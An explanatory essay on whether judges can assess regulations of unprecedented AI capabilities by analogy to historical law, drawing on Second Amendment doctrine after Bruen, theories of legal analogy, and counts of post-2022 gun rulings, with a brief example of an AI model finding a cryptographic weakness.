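# Can courts judge rules for unprecedented AI capabilities by analogy to historical regulation?

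## The question and the legal tests involved

Judicial review is the power of courts to refuse to enforce laws that conflict with a constitution. In the United States, it applies to acts of Congress and to state and city laws, and judges exercise it only when a dispute comes before them. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), a case about a marijuana user who owned a gun, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that when a government crosses from permissible regulation into infringing a right, courts have "a duty to say so."

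The Supreme Court changed the test for judging gun laws in 2022. A gun law now stands only if it fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Judges therefore compare modern laws with laws from the 1700s and 1800s, even when the weapon or the problem is new. Their decisions are evidence on whether courts can judge a rule by analogy to past regulation when the rule deals with something no earlier lawmaker encountered. This question matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems keep gaining abilities that no legislature in 1791, or even in 1991, had reason to think about.

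A facial challenge attacks a law as a whole, and under a 1987 rule the challenger must show that the law would be invalid in all circumstances. An as-applied challenge claims only that the law is invalid for one person or situation. Ali Hemani won an as-applied challenge. The Court held that the government could not prosecute him for his regular marijuana use alone, but it left open prosecutions that rest on proof of danger.

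### Means-end scrutiny

Before 2022, judges reviewed gun laws much as they review many other limits on rights, by means-end scrutiny. They asked how strong the government's aim was and how well the law served it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so a law that restricts much more than it needs to will usually fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the aim be important and that the law be substantially related to it.

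In 2012 the federal appeals court for the region applied the milder form to New York's handgun law. The state gave an unrestricted licence to carry a concealed handgun only to applicants with "proper cause," which its courts took to mean a special need for self-protection beyond that of the general community. Living in a high-crime area did not qualify. The appeals court upheld the requirement because it bore a substantial relation to an important government interest.

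This method does not require a precedent. A government defending a law about a new device can present accident figures, experiments or expert testimony, and a judge can weigh them even if nobody has regulated anything similar before. But the judge has to assess disputed claims about costs and benefits, usually without training in the field, and may simply defer to the legislature.

### Heller and the two-step test

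The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms." In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this is an individual right, centred on self-defence, and struck down a ban on handguns in the home. The Court added that the right has limits, and that its ruling did not cast doubt on longstanding bans on felons possessing guns or on carrying guns in sensitive places such as schools and government buildings.

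Two other points in *Heller* matter for new technology. The Court said that "arms" includes bearable weapons that did not exist in the eighteenth century, just as free speech includes modern forms of communication. It also said that the Amendment protects weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, a limit it drew from an old tradition of prohibiting the carrying of "dangerous and unusual weapons." Two years later, in *McDonald v. Chicago*, the Court held that the right binds states and cities too.

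*Heller* did not give lower courts a full procedure, so the federal appeals courts developed a two-step test. At the first step, the government could use historical evidence to show that the regulated activity fell outside the right as originally understood. If it succeeded, the case ended there. If the history was inconclusive or showed that the right covered the activity, the court applied means-end scrutiny. It considered how close the law came to the core of the right, which most courts took to be self-defence in the home, and how heavy the burden was. Laws that burdened the core faced strict scrutiny, and other laws faced intermediate scrutiny.

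Governments usually won under the two-step test. Justice Samuel Alito said in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026) that lower courts rejected nearly all Second Amendment claims between 2010 and 2022. Supporters of the test could answer that most of those laws were reasonable, but its critics on the Court concluded that judges were deferring to legislatures on a right whose whole purpose was to bind them.

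### The history test, step by step

The critics prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), which struck down New York's proper-cause requirement by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, called the two-step approach "one step too many" and kept the historical inquiry but rejected means-end scrutiny. Five days later, the Duke Center for Firearms Law wrote in *Bruen, Analogies, and the Quest for Goldilocks History* (2022) that the ruling had unsettled many questions the appeals courts had resolved, including which weapons the Amendment protects and whom governments may disarm.

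The history test, as Alito set it out in *Wolford*, begins with the text. A judge asks whether the law applies to "the people," whether it concerns "arms," and whether it restricts keeping or bearing them. These questions are rarely hard to answer. In *Bruen*, the challengers were two ordinary adults who wanted to carry handguns in public, and nobody disputed that they were among "the people" or that handguns were in common use.

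If the Second Amendment's text covers the conduct, the Constitution presumptively protects it. The government then bears the burden of showing that its law is consistent with the national tradition of firearm regulation, and an important public interest is no longer a sufficient defence. The government usually relies on historical analogues, meaning past laws similar enough to the modern one to justify it. The government loses if it finds none that persuade the judge.

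The judge then has to decide whether the old and new laws are "relevantly similar." In an example Thomas borrowed from two scholars of reasoning, a green truck and a green hat are alike if the standard is "things that are green," but not if it is "things you can wear." Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a comparison means little until someone specifies which similarities count. *Bruen* named two, requiring that the laws place a comparable burden on the right to armed self-defence and that the burden be comparably justified.

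In the New York case, the state pointed to surety laws of the mid-1800s, which required certain people to post a bond before carrying weapons. Thomas found that the analogy failed on the "how" because the laws worked differently. The surety laws presumed that everyone could carry, and a person had to post a bond only after someone else showed reasonable cause to fear harm, whereas New York presumed that nobody could carry without a special need.

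A historical analogue must also carry enough weight as evidence. Alito listed two factors: how many jurisdictions adopted the old law, and how well people accepted it, as shown by court rulings that approved it or by long use without challenge. The Court also considers when a law was passed, giving most attention to the periods around 1791, when the states ratified the Second Amendment, and 1868, when they ratified the Fourteenth, which applies the Second to the states. In *Bruen* it gave little weight to late nineteenth-century laws that contradicted earlier evidence. This preference makes it harder to rely on laws about technologies that arrived late, since those laws came even later.

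The outcome of a comparison depends heavily on the level of generality, which is how broadly or narrowly someone describes a law, its purpose or a problem before comparing it. New York described sensitive places, such as courthouses and polling places, as places where people gather and police are usually present, and argued that its requirement therefore resembled old bans on guns there. Thomas replied that this definition was far too broad because it would make all of Manhattan a sensitive place. He did not give a rule for how broad a description may be.

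The majority defended the test as more legitimate than means-end scrutiny and easier to administer. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that judges are poorly equipped to conduct historical surveys. The majority answered that judges need not resolve historical questions in the abstract, because they may decide each case on the record the parties compile. This makes the work manageable, but it also makes the outcome depend on what the lawyers find and choose to argue. In *Hemani*, the government rested its case on old laws about "habitual drunkards," and Gorsuch noted that the government had not tried to prove any other specific historical principle that might support the prosecution.

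Comparing the "why" raises a harder objection. To decide whether two burdens have comparable justifications, a judge must consider what each law was for, which is close to the means-end scrutiny the Court had just abolished. Thomas insisted that courts may not bring it back "under the guise of an analogical inquiry" and wrote that their task is to apply the balance the founding generation struck. That instruction gives a judge some guidance about a handgun in a city, but the founders struck no balance for devices or dangers they never knew, so the judge has to infer one from how they treated something else.

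### New problems under the history test

The majority in *Bruen* recognized at least part of this difficulty. It described some historical inquiries as fairly straightforward. If a modern law addresses a general problem that has persisted since the eighteenth century, the lack of a similar law from that time is evidence that the modern one is unconstitutional. So is proof that earlier generations addressed the problem by materially different means or rejected a similar proposal on constitutional grounds. Justice Thomas put both *Heller* and *Bruen* in this group because he considered handgun violence in cities an old problem.

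He then added that cases on "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes may require a more nuanced approach." The reasoning is presumably that a legislature's decision not to regulate guns in 1791 may reveal what it thought the right allowed, but only if the problem existed at the time. The Court did not say how a judge should decide whether it did, or what to do differently if it did not. *Bruen's "Nuanced Approach"* (Wang, 2025) found that lower courts have reached conflicting answers, and that some judges doubt the sentence prescribes a separate method at all.

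Under *Heller*, a new weapon is presumptively protected even without a historical counterpart, because the general word "arms" already covers it. But on a strict reading of *Bruen*, a new law needed a close historical counterpart. New weapons would then automatically expand the right without expanding the government's power to regulate.

In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal gun ban for people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that some courts had misunderstood the Court's earlier Second Amendment cases, which "were not meant to suggest a law trapped in amber." He reasoned that if the right extends beyond muskets and sabres, the Amendment also permits more than the exact regulations of 1791. A judge should ask whether the new law is consistent with the principles behind the regulatory tradition. As the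 Court had already said in *Bruen*, the government does not need to find a "dead ringer" or a "historical twin."

The change helps governments with new problems, since a principle can cover cases that a particular old statute cannot. But lawyers who agree on what the old laws said can still disagree about the principle behind them, because a principle, like a law, can be stated broadly or narrowly. "Governments may disarm people whom a court has found to be a threat" and "governments may disarm dangerous people" could both describe the same old statutes, but they would justify very different modern ones.

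Two rulings of June 2026 kept this framework. In *Hemani*, Gorsuch wrote that the more closely a modern law mirrors a well-established analogue in purpose and operation, the more likely it is to survive. He added that courts should be sensitive to the fact that early Americans did not know many of today's drugs, but the government still lost. In *Wolford*, which struck down a Hawaii rule on carrying guns in shops and other private property open to the public, Alito came closest to addressing novelty directly. He wrote that when a modern law addresses a situation that could not have arisen when the states ratified the relevant amendments, a close match is too much to demand, but the old law must still be close enough in its how and why to support an inference that the modern restriction fits the right. He conceded that the test is "not mechanical" and calls for judgment, and observed that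 the majority and the dissent in *Rahimi* had applied the same test and reached opposite results.

The test is still developing. The law firm McGuireWoods reported that, in the last two weeks of the same term, the Court also agreed to hear further firearms litigation.

### An AI capability without precedent

For the purposes of legal analogy, an AI capability is unprecedented when no earlier technology had a comparable ability for lawmakers to regulate. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check things such as whether a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a US government contest for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers.

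HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, and the usage fees were roughly $100,000. The scheme's security rests on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could mount an attack, but it left open whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

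The practical damage was small because nobody had deployed HAWK and its larger keys remained impractical to attack. The contest exists to expose such flaws before deployment. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier part of the same standards effort, also failed late, when an attack that took an hour on a laptop broke it completely.

The way the work was done was new. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and gave mostly project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Copies of the model did the mathematics, working in parallel and exchanging messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The ability also developed quickly, since Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

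If a legislature wanted to restrict access to models with this ability, a lawyer could describe the problem broadly as codebreaking, which is centuries old, and look for analogues among past controls on secret communication or dangerous knowledge. The lawyer could also describe it narrowly as the sale of expert-level cryptanalysis by the hour to non-experts, which no old law addresses. Both descriptions are accurate, and the facts of the HAWK case do not favour either one. The "why" is also hard to settle, because the same ability lets defenders test a standard before billions of people depend on it.

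### Why gun cases bear on AI laws

Courts do not currently review AI laws under the history test, which applies to Second Amendment claims and compares a law with the tradition of firearm regulation. Challenges to AI statutes rest on other parts of the Constitution, where courts still regularly use means-end scrutiny. In *Bruen*, the Supreme Court rejected judicial deference to legislative balancing in gun cases but called such deference appropriate elsewhere.

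Courts do use history in some of those other areas. Thomas noted that a government claiming a type of speech is unprotected must generally show that it has long been outside the First Amendment, and that courts consult founding-era practice on a defendant's right to confront witnesses. But a government that fails to prove a historical exception in a free-speech case can often still defend its law under means-end scrutiny, while one that fails on history in a gun case has no other way to defend its law.

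The gun cases are informative because the history test requires judges to defend their analogies, which they don't have to do in most fields. A judge must name the old law, say how and why it burdened the right, and explain in writing whether the modern law is close enough. Many judges have applied the test to the same new weapons and modern problems, often using the same old statutes, so a reader can compare their reasoning closely.

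The share of gun laws that courts strike down is a poor forecast for AI laws. Courts can strike down a gun law because the government found no good historical analogue, but they would not strike down an AI law for that reason if they reviewed it under a different test. It is more useful to know whether judges agree on which similarities matter when they start from the same new facts and the same old laws.

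## What the theory of legal analogy predicts

Legal theorists argued about analogy long before *Bruen*, and they disagree about whether judges who start from the same facts and the same old laws will reach the same result. In the standard account, a judge compares a source case, which a court has already decided, with a target case, which is undecided. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, set out five steps in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021). First, the source case has certain features. Second, the target case shares some of them and may have others. Third, the law treats the source case in a particular way. Fourth, some principle explains that treatment. Fifth, if that principle also covers the target case, the law should treat it the same way.

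In *Hannah v Peel* (1945), for example, an English court had to decide whether a brooch found in the window frame of a requisitioned house belonged to the soldier who found it while stationed there or to the owner of the house. An earlier court had let a man keep banknotes he found on the floor of a shop. Another had awarded gold rings found in the mud at the bottom of a pool to the company that owned the land. The brooch was like the rings because it lay hidden in someone's property, and like the banknotes because the owner of the premises had never controlled it. The judge gave the brooch to the soldier. That result follows from a rule that finders keep what the owner of the premises never controlled, but not from a rule that landowners own whatever lies hidden on their property.

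Sunstein thinks finding the principle is the hardest step. He thinks judges often do this through "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on a modest principle but not on any deeper theory. Two judges who disagree about what justifies private property could both think that the brooch is more like the banknotes. The account in Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) starts from a similarity "seen between cases." Scott Brewer argued in 1996 that the process is a form of abduction, the kind of inference a doctor makes from symptoms to a diagnosis. The judge looks for a rule that would explain the decided cases and then applies it to the new one.

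### Doubts about whether analogy constrains judges

If the principle settles the case, the comparison may add nothing. In *Bad Beginnings* (1996), Larry Alexander called analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy" and argued that it is not among the ways lawyers reason. On this account, a judge who claims to follow a resemblance is really announcing a rule chosen on policy grounds.

A 2013 Supreme Court case that Blocher and Ruben discuss in *Originalism-by-Analogy and Second Amendment Adjudication* (2023) gives the sceptics some support. The majority held that a man's floating home was not a "vessel" under maritime law, because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed, to a practical degree, to carry people or things over water. If the principle had been "anything that floats," the man would have lost. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer concluded that the home had simply looked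 to the Court more like a house than a boat.

But Schauer did not think such impressions were arbitrary. He and Barbara Spellman, from whom Justice Thomas borrowed the green truck and the green hat, argued in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017) that people perceive similarities through their knowledge and training, so lawyers see likenesses that other people miss. Their account makes analogy more than disguised lawmaking. But it also suggests that judges will be less reliable on matters outside their training, and the history test requires them to compare both old statutes and modern weapons.

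### The principle missing from the history test

Blocher and Ruben argue that the history test requires judges to draw analogies without giving them a workable principle of relevance. In ordinary legal analogy, the earlier court has usually explained its decision, so a later judge can look for the principle in its reasons. The history test instead compares statutes, often two centuries apart. An old statute may not state its reasons, and the legislators who voted for it may have had several different ones. *Bruen* directs judges to compare how and why each law imposes its burden, but does not settle how to describe a law's purpose or how similar two burdens must be.

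A judge who has no principle for deciding whether laws are similar may count old laws instead. In *Antonyuk*, a challenge to New York's list of gun-free places, a federal trial judge issued three opinions in about ten weeks. In the second, the judge wrote that an old law is not an analogue if it is "clearly more distinguishable than it is similar," and required at least three analogues to make a tradition. In the third, the judge added that the old laws had to govern more than 15 percent of the population. The ban on guns in places of worship was unconstitutional in the first opinion, constitutional in the second and unconstitutional again in the third. The judge attributed the changes to better briefing and further thought about the old laws, which fairly explains some of them. But neither the three-law minimum nor the 15 percent threshold helps a judge decide whether a modern law is similar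 to an old one.

Judges who do look for a principle may find several. In a 2023 case about a man who had lied to obtain food stamps, three judges on one appeals court each gave a different reason why early governments disarmed certain groups. One thought the groups had threatened the orderly functioning of society, another that they were disloyal to the sovereign, and the third that they seemed unwilling to obey the law. Blocher and Ruben reply that legislators could have had more than one reason, and that a judge can test a modern law against each. This works when every principle leads to the same answer, but otherwise the judge still has to choose among them.

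Samantha Barrera, in *Unreason by Analogy* (2025), identifies three flaws in reasoning by analogy. The first is relying on surface features. A kiwifruit looks like a tennis ball, since both are round, green and furry, but it is more analogous to a banana because both are fruit. A judge can likewise match two laws because they look similar, or reject a good match because they look different. The second flaw is that a broad standard can make very different things analogous. A kiwifruit is like a panda if the standard is "furry things from China." Barrera quotes a 2024 article in which Schauer and Spellman call any analogical argument "highly manipulable." The third flaw is a lack of knowledge, because a judge needs to understand both firearms and history to see which similarities matter.

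The history test is stricter than the panda example suggests. A judge must compare the "how" and "why" of the rules, so cannot rely on just any matching feature. Most of the judge's remaining discretion is in how broadly or narrowly to describe the "why."

### The choice of a level of generality

The Supreme Court has argued about this choice since well before *Bruen*. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), a man sought a relationship with his biological daughter, whose mother was married to someone else. Justice Antonin Scalia said the Court should consult the most specific tradition available, so he asked whether American law had traditionally protected the parental rights of "an adulterous natural father." He found that it had not. Justice William Brennan disagreed with Scalia's description of the interest rather than with the historical facts. He described it as the interest of a parent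 and child in their relationship, which tradition plainly did protect.

Scalia's rule has the advantage of giving every judge the same starting point. But Blocher and Ruben point out that it might have reversed the result in *Bruen*. The challengers wanted to carry concealed handguns, and *Heller* had acknowledged that most nineteenth-century courts that considered bans on concealed carry upheld them. The *Bruen* majority instead described the right more broadly, as one to carry handguns in public for self-defence. Blocher and Siegel (2025) object that judges can describe the right broadly and the power to regulate narrowly. Blocher and Ruben would describe both broadly, which removes this bias but makes it easier to find support for almost any law.

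According to *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026), the Court in *Rahimi* drew a purpose from the old laws that was narrower than "public safety" but broader than the particular circumstances those laws addressed. Justice Barrett wrote in a concurrence that historical regulations reveal "a principle, not a mold." That explains why a judge should generalize from the old statute, but not how far. The same difficulty arose in *Wolford*, where both sides relied on colonial hunting laws that restricted armed entry onto private land but, as Maureen Brady wrote in *Property v. Guns* (2026), disagreed fundamentally about what those laws represent.

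New technology makes the choice harder because a narrow description may leave nothing to compare. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device, and Justice Scalia's majority opinion drew on eighteenth-century law. Justice Alito objected that it was hard to imagine a constable of that period hiding in a coach for long enough to monitor its owner's movements. Scalia replied that it didn't matter whether an old analogue existed, because the Court only had to decide whether the tracking was a "search" in the original meaning of the word. A judge in a gun case cannot stop at original meaning, because the government must still show a tradition of regulation.

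### Why governments need two descriptions

Jacob Charles, a law professor whose argument Wang recounts, observed that the history test also gives a government conflicting incentives when it defends a law about a new problem. To find a historical analogue, the government should describe the law's purpose broadly, because many old laws aimed to prevent violence. To qualify for the nuanced approach, it should describe the problem narrowly, because violence itself is as old as the country. Challengers, by contrast, do best if the problem sounds old and the purpose sounds peculiar to the modern law.

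Judges have used both kinds of description. One court decided that a federal age limit on buying guns addressed "teenage impetuousness and rashness." Because that problem obviously existed in 1791, the court declined to take a nuanced approach. Other judges, considering a similar limit, described the problem as firearm violence by people under 21, which they could more easily call new.

The government's two claims can both be true. Legislatures may always have tried to protect crowds from violence, even though one person has only recently been able to kill dozens of people in minutes. But Wang points out that some courts might require the "why" of a law to match the problem it addresses. The government would then have to describe the same thing as both familiar and unprecedented. Wang suggests that holding judges to the legislature's own materials would limit their freedom to invent a problem.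 That would help, though legislatures could write their findings with the test in mind.

### What legislative silence can prove

Under the history test, a lack of old laws counts against a modern one if the problem already existed. That inference is sound only if a legislature that thought it had the power to act would probably have done so. Suppose a problem was serious enough that such a legislature would have passed a law 80 percent of the time and stayed silent the other 20 percent. A legislature that thought the Constitution barred the law would almost always have stayed silent. Silence would then be about five times as likely from a legislature that thought it lacked the power, so it would be evidence of what people thought the Constitution allowed. If the problem did not exist, both legislatures would have stayed silent, so their silence would not be evidence of what they believed.

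Fredrick Vars's 2024 essay on the subject is titled *The Dog That Didn't Bark Is Rewriting the Second Amendment*. The title alludes to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence is a clue because the dog would have barked at a stranger. Wang cites the essay when warning that the history test already gives past silence too much constitutional weight.

Much of the lack of gun regulation in 1791 had causes unrelated to rights. Blocher and Ruben note that Americans then mostly owned muzzle-loading guns, which they did not generally keep loaded, and that fewer than a tenth of firearms were handguns. People who killed members of their household almost always used whatever was at hand, such as axes, knives or fists. A federal court in Oregon found no known mass shooting with ten or more deaths before 1949. Domestic violence was common, but lawmakers did little about it because they did not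 take it seriously, so their inaction is not evidence that they thought they lacked the power to act.

The surviving record is also incomplete, because most gun regulation was local and historians have not found all of it. The District of Columbia asked the historian Zachary Schrag whether a team could adequately research the tradition of regulating guns on mass transit in 60 days, and he said no. Even a complete record would leave out the views of most of the population, since women and most Black Americans could not vote for the legislators who made these laws.

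Oliver Wendell Holmes told a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who heard a suit over a broken churn. The justice searched the statutes, found nothing about churns and ruled for the defendant. Blocher and Ruben see the same mistake when a judge rejects a modern gun law because no old law mentions the same place or device. The absence of a similar old law is more informative when legislators knew of a danger and chose a milder response. Early communities, for example, regulated the storage of gunpowder because it could start fires, which shows that they were willing to act on risks they recognized.

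### The defence of the history test

J. Joel Alicea, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, offers the most comprehensive defence of the *Bruen* test. In *Bruen Was Right* (2025), he acknowledges that nearly all constitutional scholars, including many who favour original meaning, consider the test a mistake. He argues that it has a sound theoretical basis and a principled method, and that it can replace judicial balancing. He also argues that problems such as choosing the level of generality recur throughout constitutional law. This is a strong reply to critics who prefer means-end scrutiny, because a judge who asks whether a law serves an important interest must also decide whether to call that interest "public safety" or something much narrower.

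*Brief of Amicus Curiae J. Joel Alicea in Support of Petitioners* (2025), filed in *Wolford*, acknowledges that this level-of-generality problem is built into the history test's analogical reasoning. Alicea answers in part that a principle should have a basis in positive law, meaning law made by a legislature or court. Under that requirement, a judge can't simply attribute an attractive idea to the founders. In a passage quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2025), Alicea wrote that he had found no evidence of a principle that people generally held to be part of the right but that never entered positive law.

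This requirement excludes some principles, but a dispute over Florida's ban on gun purchases by people aged 18 to 20 shows its limits. Chief Judge William Pryor supported the ban by citing founding-era law that denied people under 21 the capacity to make contracts. The lawyer Stephen Halbrook, who wrote the Libertarian Guide article, objected that no founding-era law made it a crime for a minor to buy a gun, and that a 1792 statute required men to arm themselves for the militia from the age of 18. He thought Pryor had reasoned at too high a level of generality. But the contract rules were also positive law, so both men could satisfy Alicea's requirement and still disagree about what followed from it.

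*The Wrong Level of Generality* (2025) proposes that judges look first for distinctly similar founding-era gun laws, and turn to more abstract principles only afterwards. Under *Bruen*, courts should also favour the interpretation more consistent with the Second Amendment's command when several are plausible. Together these rules could produce considerable agreement among judges. But a new problem is less likely to have a close match in the old statutes, so some of that agreement would come from ruling against the government whenever the history is unclear.

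*The General-Law Right to Bear Arms* (2024), by William Baude and Robert Leider, offers a broader defence based on how courts work in general. It argues that judges need to identify the principles that once separated valid regulations from infringements and then apply them to modern laws. It treats extending old principles to new facts as a basic tool of legal reasoning. Courts did this when they decided who owned the brooch, and all law based on precedent depends on it. Alicea accordingly reads the nuanced approach not as a separate test but as an observation that an analogy to something unprecedented will necessarily be looser.

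Brannon Denning and Glenn Reynolds, also law professors, doubt that *Bruen*'s explanation of the method will help lower courts much once the relevant history runs out. Schauer emphasized that precedent differs from analogy. A judge must follow a binding precedent even if it seems wrong, but a judge who is free to choose among old statutes can pick the one that supports the preferred result. The history test may come to work more like precedent. Blocher and Ruben expect that once an appeals court has identified a principle, such as dangerousness, later judges will just ask whether a group is dangerous. The first cases on each new problem would then be the hardest, and they would shape the later ones.

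### Predictions for the gun cases

If the critics are right that the test lacks a principle of relevance, judges should disagree more about new problems than about old ones, because new problems have fewer close analogues and the absence of past regulation is less informative. Judges who disagree should also cite many of the same old statutes but describe them at different levels of generality. If they rely mainly on different statutes, the trouble may instead be the historical record or the lawyers' research.

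Alexander's view implies that judges will rely on their policy preferences when history doesn't settle a case, so political divisions should be greatest where there is the least relevant history. Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2025) reported partisan polarization in how judges apply the test, but the sceptics' prediction also requires the divisions to grow as the facts become more novel. Schauer and Spellman's account implies that shared legal training should produce some agreement even about unfamiliar facts.

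The defence predicts that judges will converge when they follow the same rules for choosing a level of generality. Blocher and Ruben's account also predicts convergence once higher courts have settled the principle, so a decline in disagreement over the years would not show which is right. Rulings on a new problem before any higher court has decided it are better evidence, but agreement in those rulings could still have other causes. Before 2022, for example, judges agreed with one another in most gun cases while mostly deferring to legislatures.

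## Counts of gun rulings since 2022

Testing these predictions requires three measurements: how often courts strike down gun laws, how often they disagree about the same law, and how well a judge's party predicts the result. These can vary independently. Suppose challengers win one case in ten. If every judge would strike down the same one of ten laws and uphold the other nine, the judges never disagree. If each judge rules for challengers at random a tenth of the time, two judges who consider the same law will reach opposite results 18 percent of the time. And if one party's judges rule for challengers in a fifth of their cases while an equal number from the other party never do, the overall rate is still one in ten, but a challenger's chance of winning depends heavily on the judge's party.

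In this research, a judge's party means the party of the president who appointed the judge.

### How often gun laws fall

In *One Year Post-Bruen*, Ruben, Smart and Rowhani-Rahbar (2024) searched for every Second Amendment ruling by federal courts and state appeals courts in the year after *Bruen*. They found 326 opinions that decided 464 challenges. They counted challenges rather than opinions because one opinion may uphold a gun ban in schools and strike down one in theatres. Law students recorded whether each case was civil or criminal, what kind of law was challenged, which president had appointed the judge, and who won. A challenge counted as a success if the court granted any part of what the challenger asked for. When different students recoded 13 percent of the opinions, their answers matched the original ones more than 90 percent of the time.

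Challengers succeeded 98 times, or 21 percent. The researchers compared this with *From Theory to Doctrine* (Ruben and Blocher 2018), which coded more than a thousand challenges from the years after *Heller*. In that period, challengers won 15 percent of civil claims and 6 percent of criminal ones, or about 9 percent overall. The overall success rate therefore more than doubled after *Bruen*. The civil rate rose to 55 percent, while criminal defendants did no better than before, winning 5 percent of the time.

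Litigation in two states accounts for much of that jump. New York and New Jersey responded to *Bruen* by banning guns in long lists of places, and the suits against those bans, including *Antonyuk*, produced 80 of the 464 challenges and 61 of the 98 successes. Without those challenges, the overall success rate is just under 10 percent, about what it was before *Bruen*. The civil rate falls to about 30 percent, still twice its earlier level. Just two trial judges made the 61 rulings, so they are weaker evidence about judges in general than 61 separate decisions would be. The civil rate also depends on how claims are counted. Bernabei reports in *Bruen as Heller* that Jacob Charles, who grouped claims by topic instead of counting each banned place, found a rate of 41 percent.

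The results also varied by type of law. Challenges to bans on guns in particular places succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent after *Heller*. For rules on permits to carry guns in public, the rate rose from 9 to 33 percent, and for restrictions on types of weapon, from 13 to 23 percent. Half of the challenges concerned who may have a gun, and their success rate barely changed, from 4 to 6 percent. Challenges to bans on felons having guns made up a third of the dataset, and only one of the 156 succeeded.

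Those 156 cases pull the average down, and they reflect criminal defence lawyers' incentives more than the strength of gun laws in general. A lawyer whose client faces prison has little to lose by adding a constitutional argument. Federal gun-rights decisions rose from 121 in 2021 to 865 in 2023, according to Axios' *Your gun rights depend on which judge you get* (2024), a report on a draft paper by Brown, Epstein and Gulati. If many of the extra claims were weak, the success rate could stay low even while judges became more willing to strike down laws.

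Civil challengers, by contrast, can choose which laws to attack and often where to sue. Federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi heard more challenges than federal courts in the region that includes Maryland, even though those three states have relatively lax gun laws. Ruben and colleagues suggest that people challenging federal laws may have sued there hoping for sympathetic judges. Because people choose which cases to bring, a success rate can't be read as the share of American gun laws that would fail the history test.

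### How often courts disagree about the same law

Ruben and colleagues also sorted the challenges into 81 narrower types, such as age limits or magazine limits. Forty-four of these drew at least two challenges, and in 25 of them (57 percent), at least one court granted relief and another denied it. The researchers knew of no similar calculation for the years before *Bruen*, so the figure alone can't show that disagreement increased. But before *Bruen*, every court that considered the federal gun ban for people under domestic-violence restraining orders had upheld it. In the year after the decision, challengers won three times in ten.

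The 57 percent figure is a crude measure because a single contrary ruling makes a type of law count as split. The felon bans count as split at 155 to 1. So do the bans for people convicted of domestic-violence misdemeanours, where only one of 11 challenges succeeded. In that case, the judge found the defendant's constitutional argument plausible enough to let him withdraw his guilty plea, but upheld the ban in the same opinion. Even one judge who changed position, as the judge in *Antonyuk* did on guns in places of worship, could create a split.

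A more informative measure is the chance that two rulings picked at random conflict. If challengers won *w* out of *n* challenges, that chance is 2*w*(*n* − *w*) / *n*(*n* − 1). Judges who decided by tossing a coin would conflict half the time on average. Applying the formula to the first-year counts gives these results:

| Law challenged | Successful challenges | Chance that two rulings conflict |
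|---|---|---|
| Gun bans for felons | 1 of 156 | 1% |
| Gun bans for domestic-violence misdemeanants | 1 of 11 | 18% |
| Limits on large-capacity magazines | 2 of 8 | 43% |
| Gun bans for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | 3 of 10 | 47% |
| Bans on assault weapons | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| Age limits, usually 21 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Courts agreed almost completely about felons, but on the last four types of law they conflicted about as often as if they had decided at random. The samples are so small that one more successful challenge to an age limit would have cut the last figure from 60 to 40 percent.

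The agreement about felons isn't good evidence for the history test, because the Supreme Court had already said in *Heller* that it was not casting doubt on longstanding felon bans. Bernabei found that some courts relied on that passage, or on their own pre-*Bruen* rulings, without examining the history. The four most contested laws also don't fit the prediction that disagreement comes mainly from new problems. Two concern modern weapons and equipment, but the other two concern violent partners and reckless young people, both familiar problems in 1791. Neither Ruben and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues coded how new each problem was, so this comparison is only suggestive.

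Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from differences in the facts. Two judges hearing as-applied challenges could agree that governments may disarm dangerous people, yet one could rule for a man who once lied on a form and the other against a man who shot at his neighbour. Ruben and colleagues acknowledge that their categories miss such differences. But differences in the facts explain less of the conflict over rifle and magazine bans, because those bans apply to nearly everyone and the challenger's own history rarely matters.

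Jacobi and Conley (2026), in *Is Bruen the New Usery?*, looked at the reasoning behind conflicting rulings on several kinds of law, including bans on guns without serial numbers and gun bans for people under felony indictment. They found that courts disagreed about how common a weapon was, how similar early laws were to modern ones, which historical period counted, and even whether the history test applied. State courts disagreed in these ways even about identical provisions. These examples show disagreement at nearly every step of the test, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

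### How far a judge's party predicts the result

In the first year, federal trial judges appointed by Republicans granted relief in 33 percent of challenges (86 of 261), compared with 2 percent (3 of 131) for those appointed by Democrats. But both judges in the New York and New Jersey litigation were George W. Bush appointees, and without their cases the Republican figure drops to 14 percent and the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 12.

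Ruben and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of the appointing president's party while holding the type of case and the type of law constant. Republican appointees were 1.8 times as likely as Democratic appointees to grant relief, and the results were similar without the outlying cases. But the type of case and the type of law alone accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in outcomes, and adding party raised this only to 47 percent. Party added little partly because the dataset contains so many criminal claims that almost every judge rejects.

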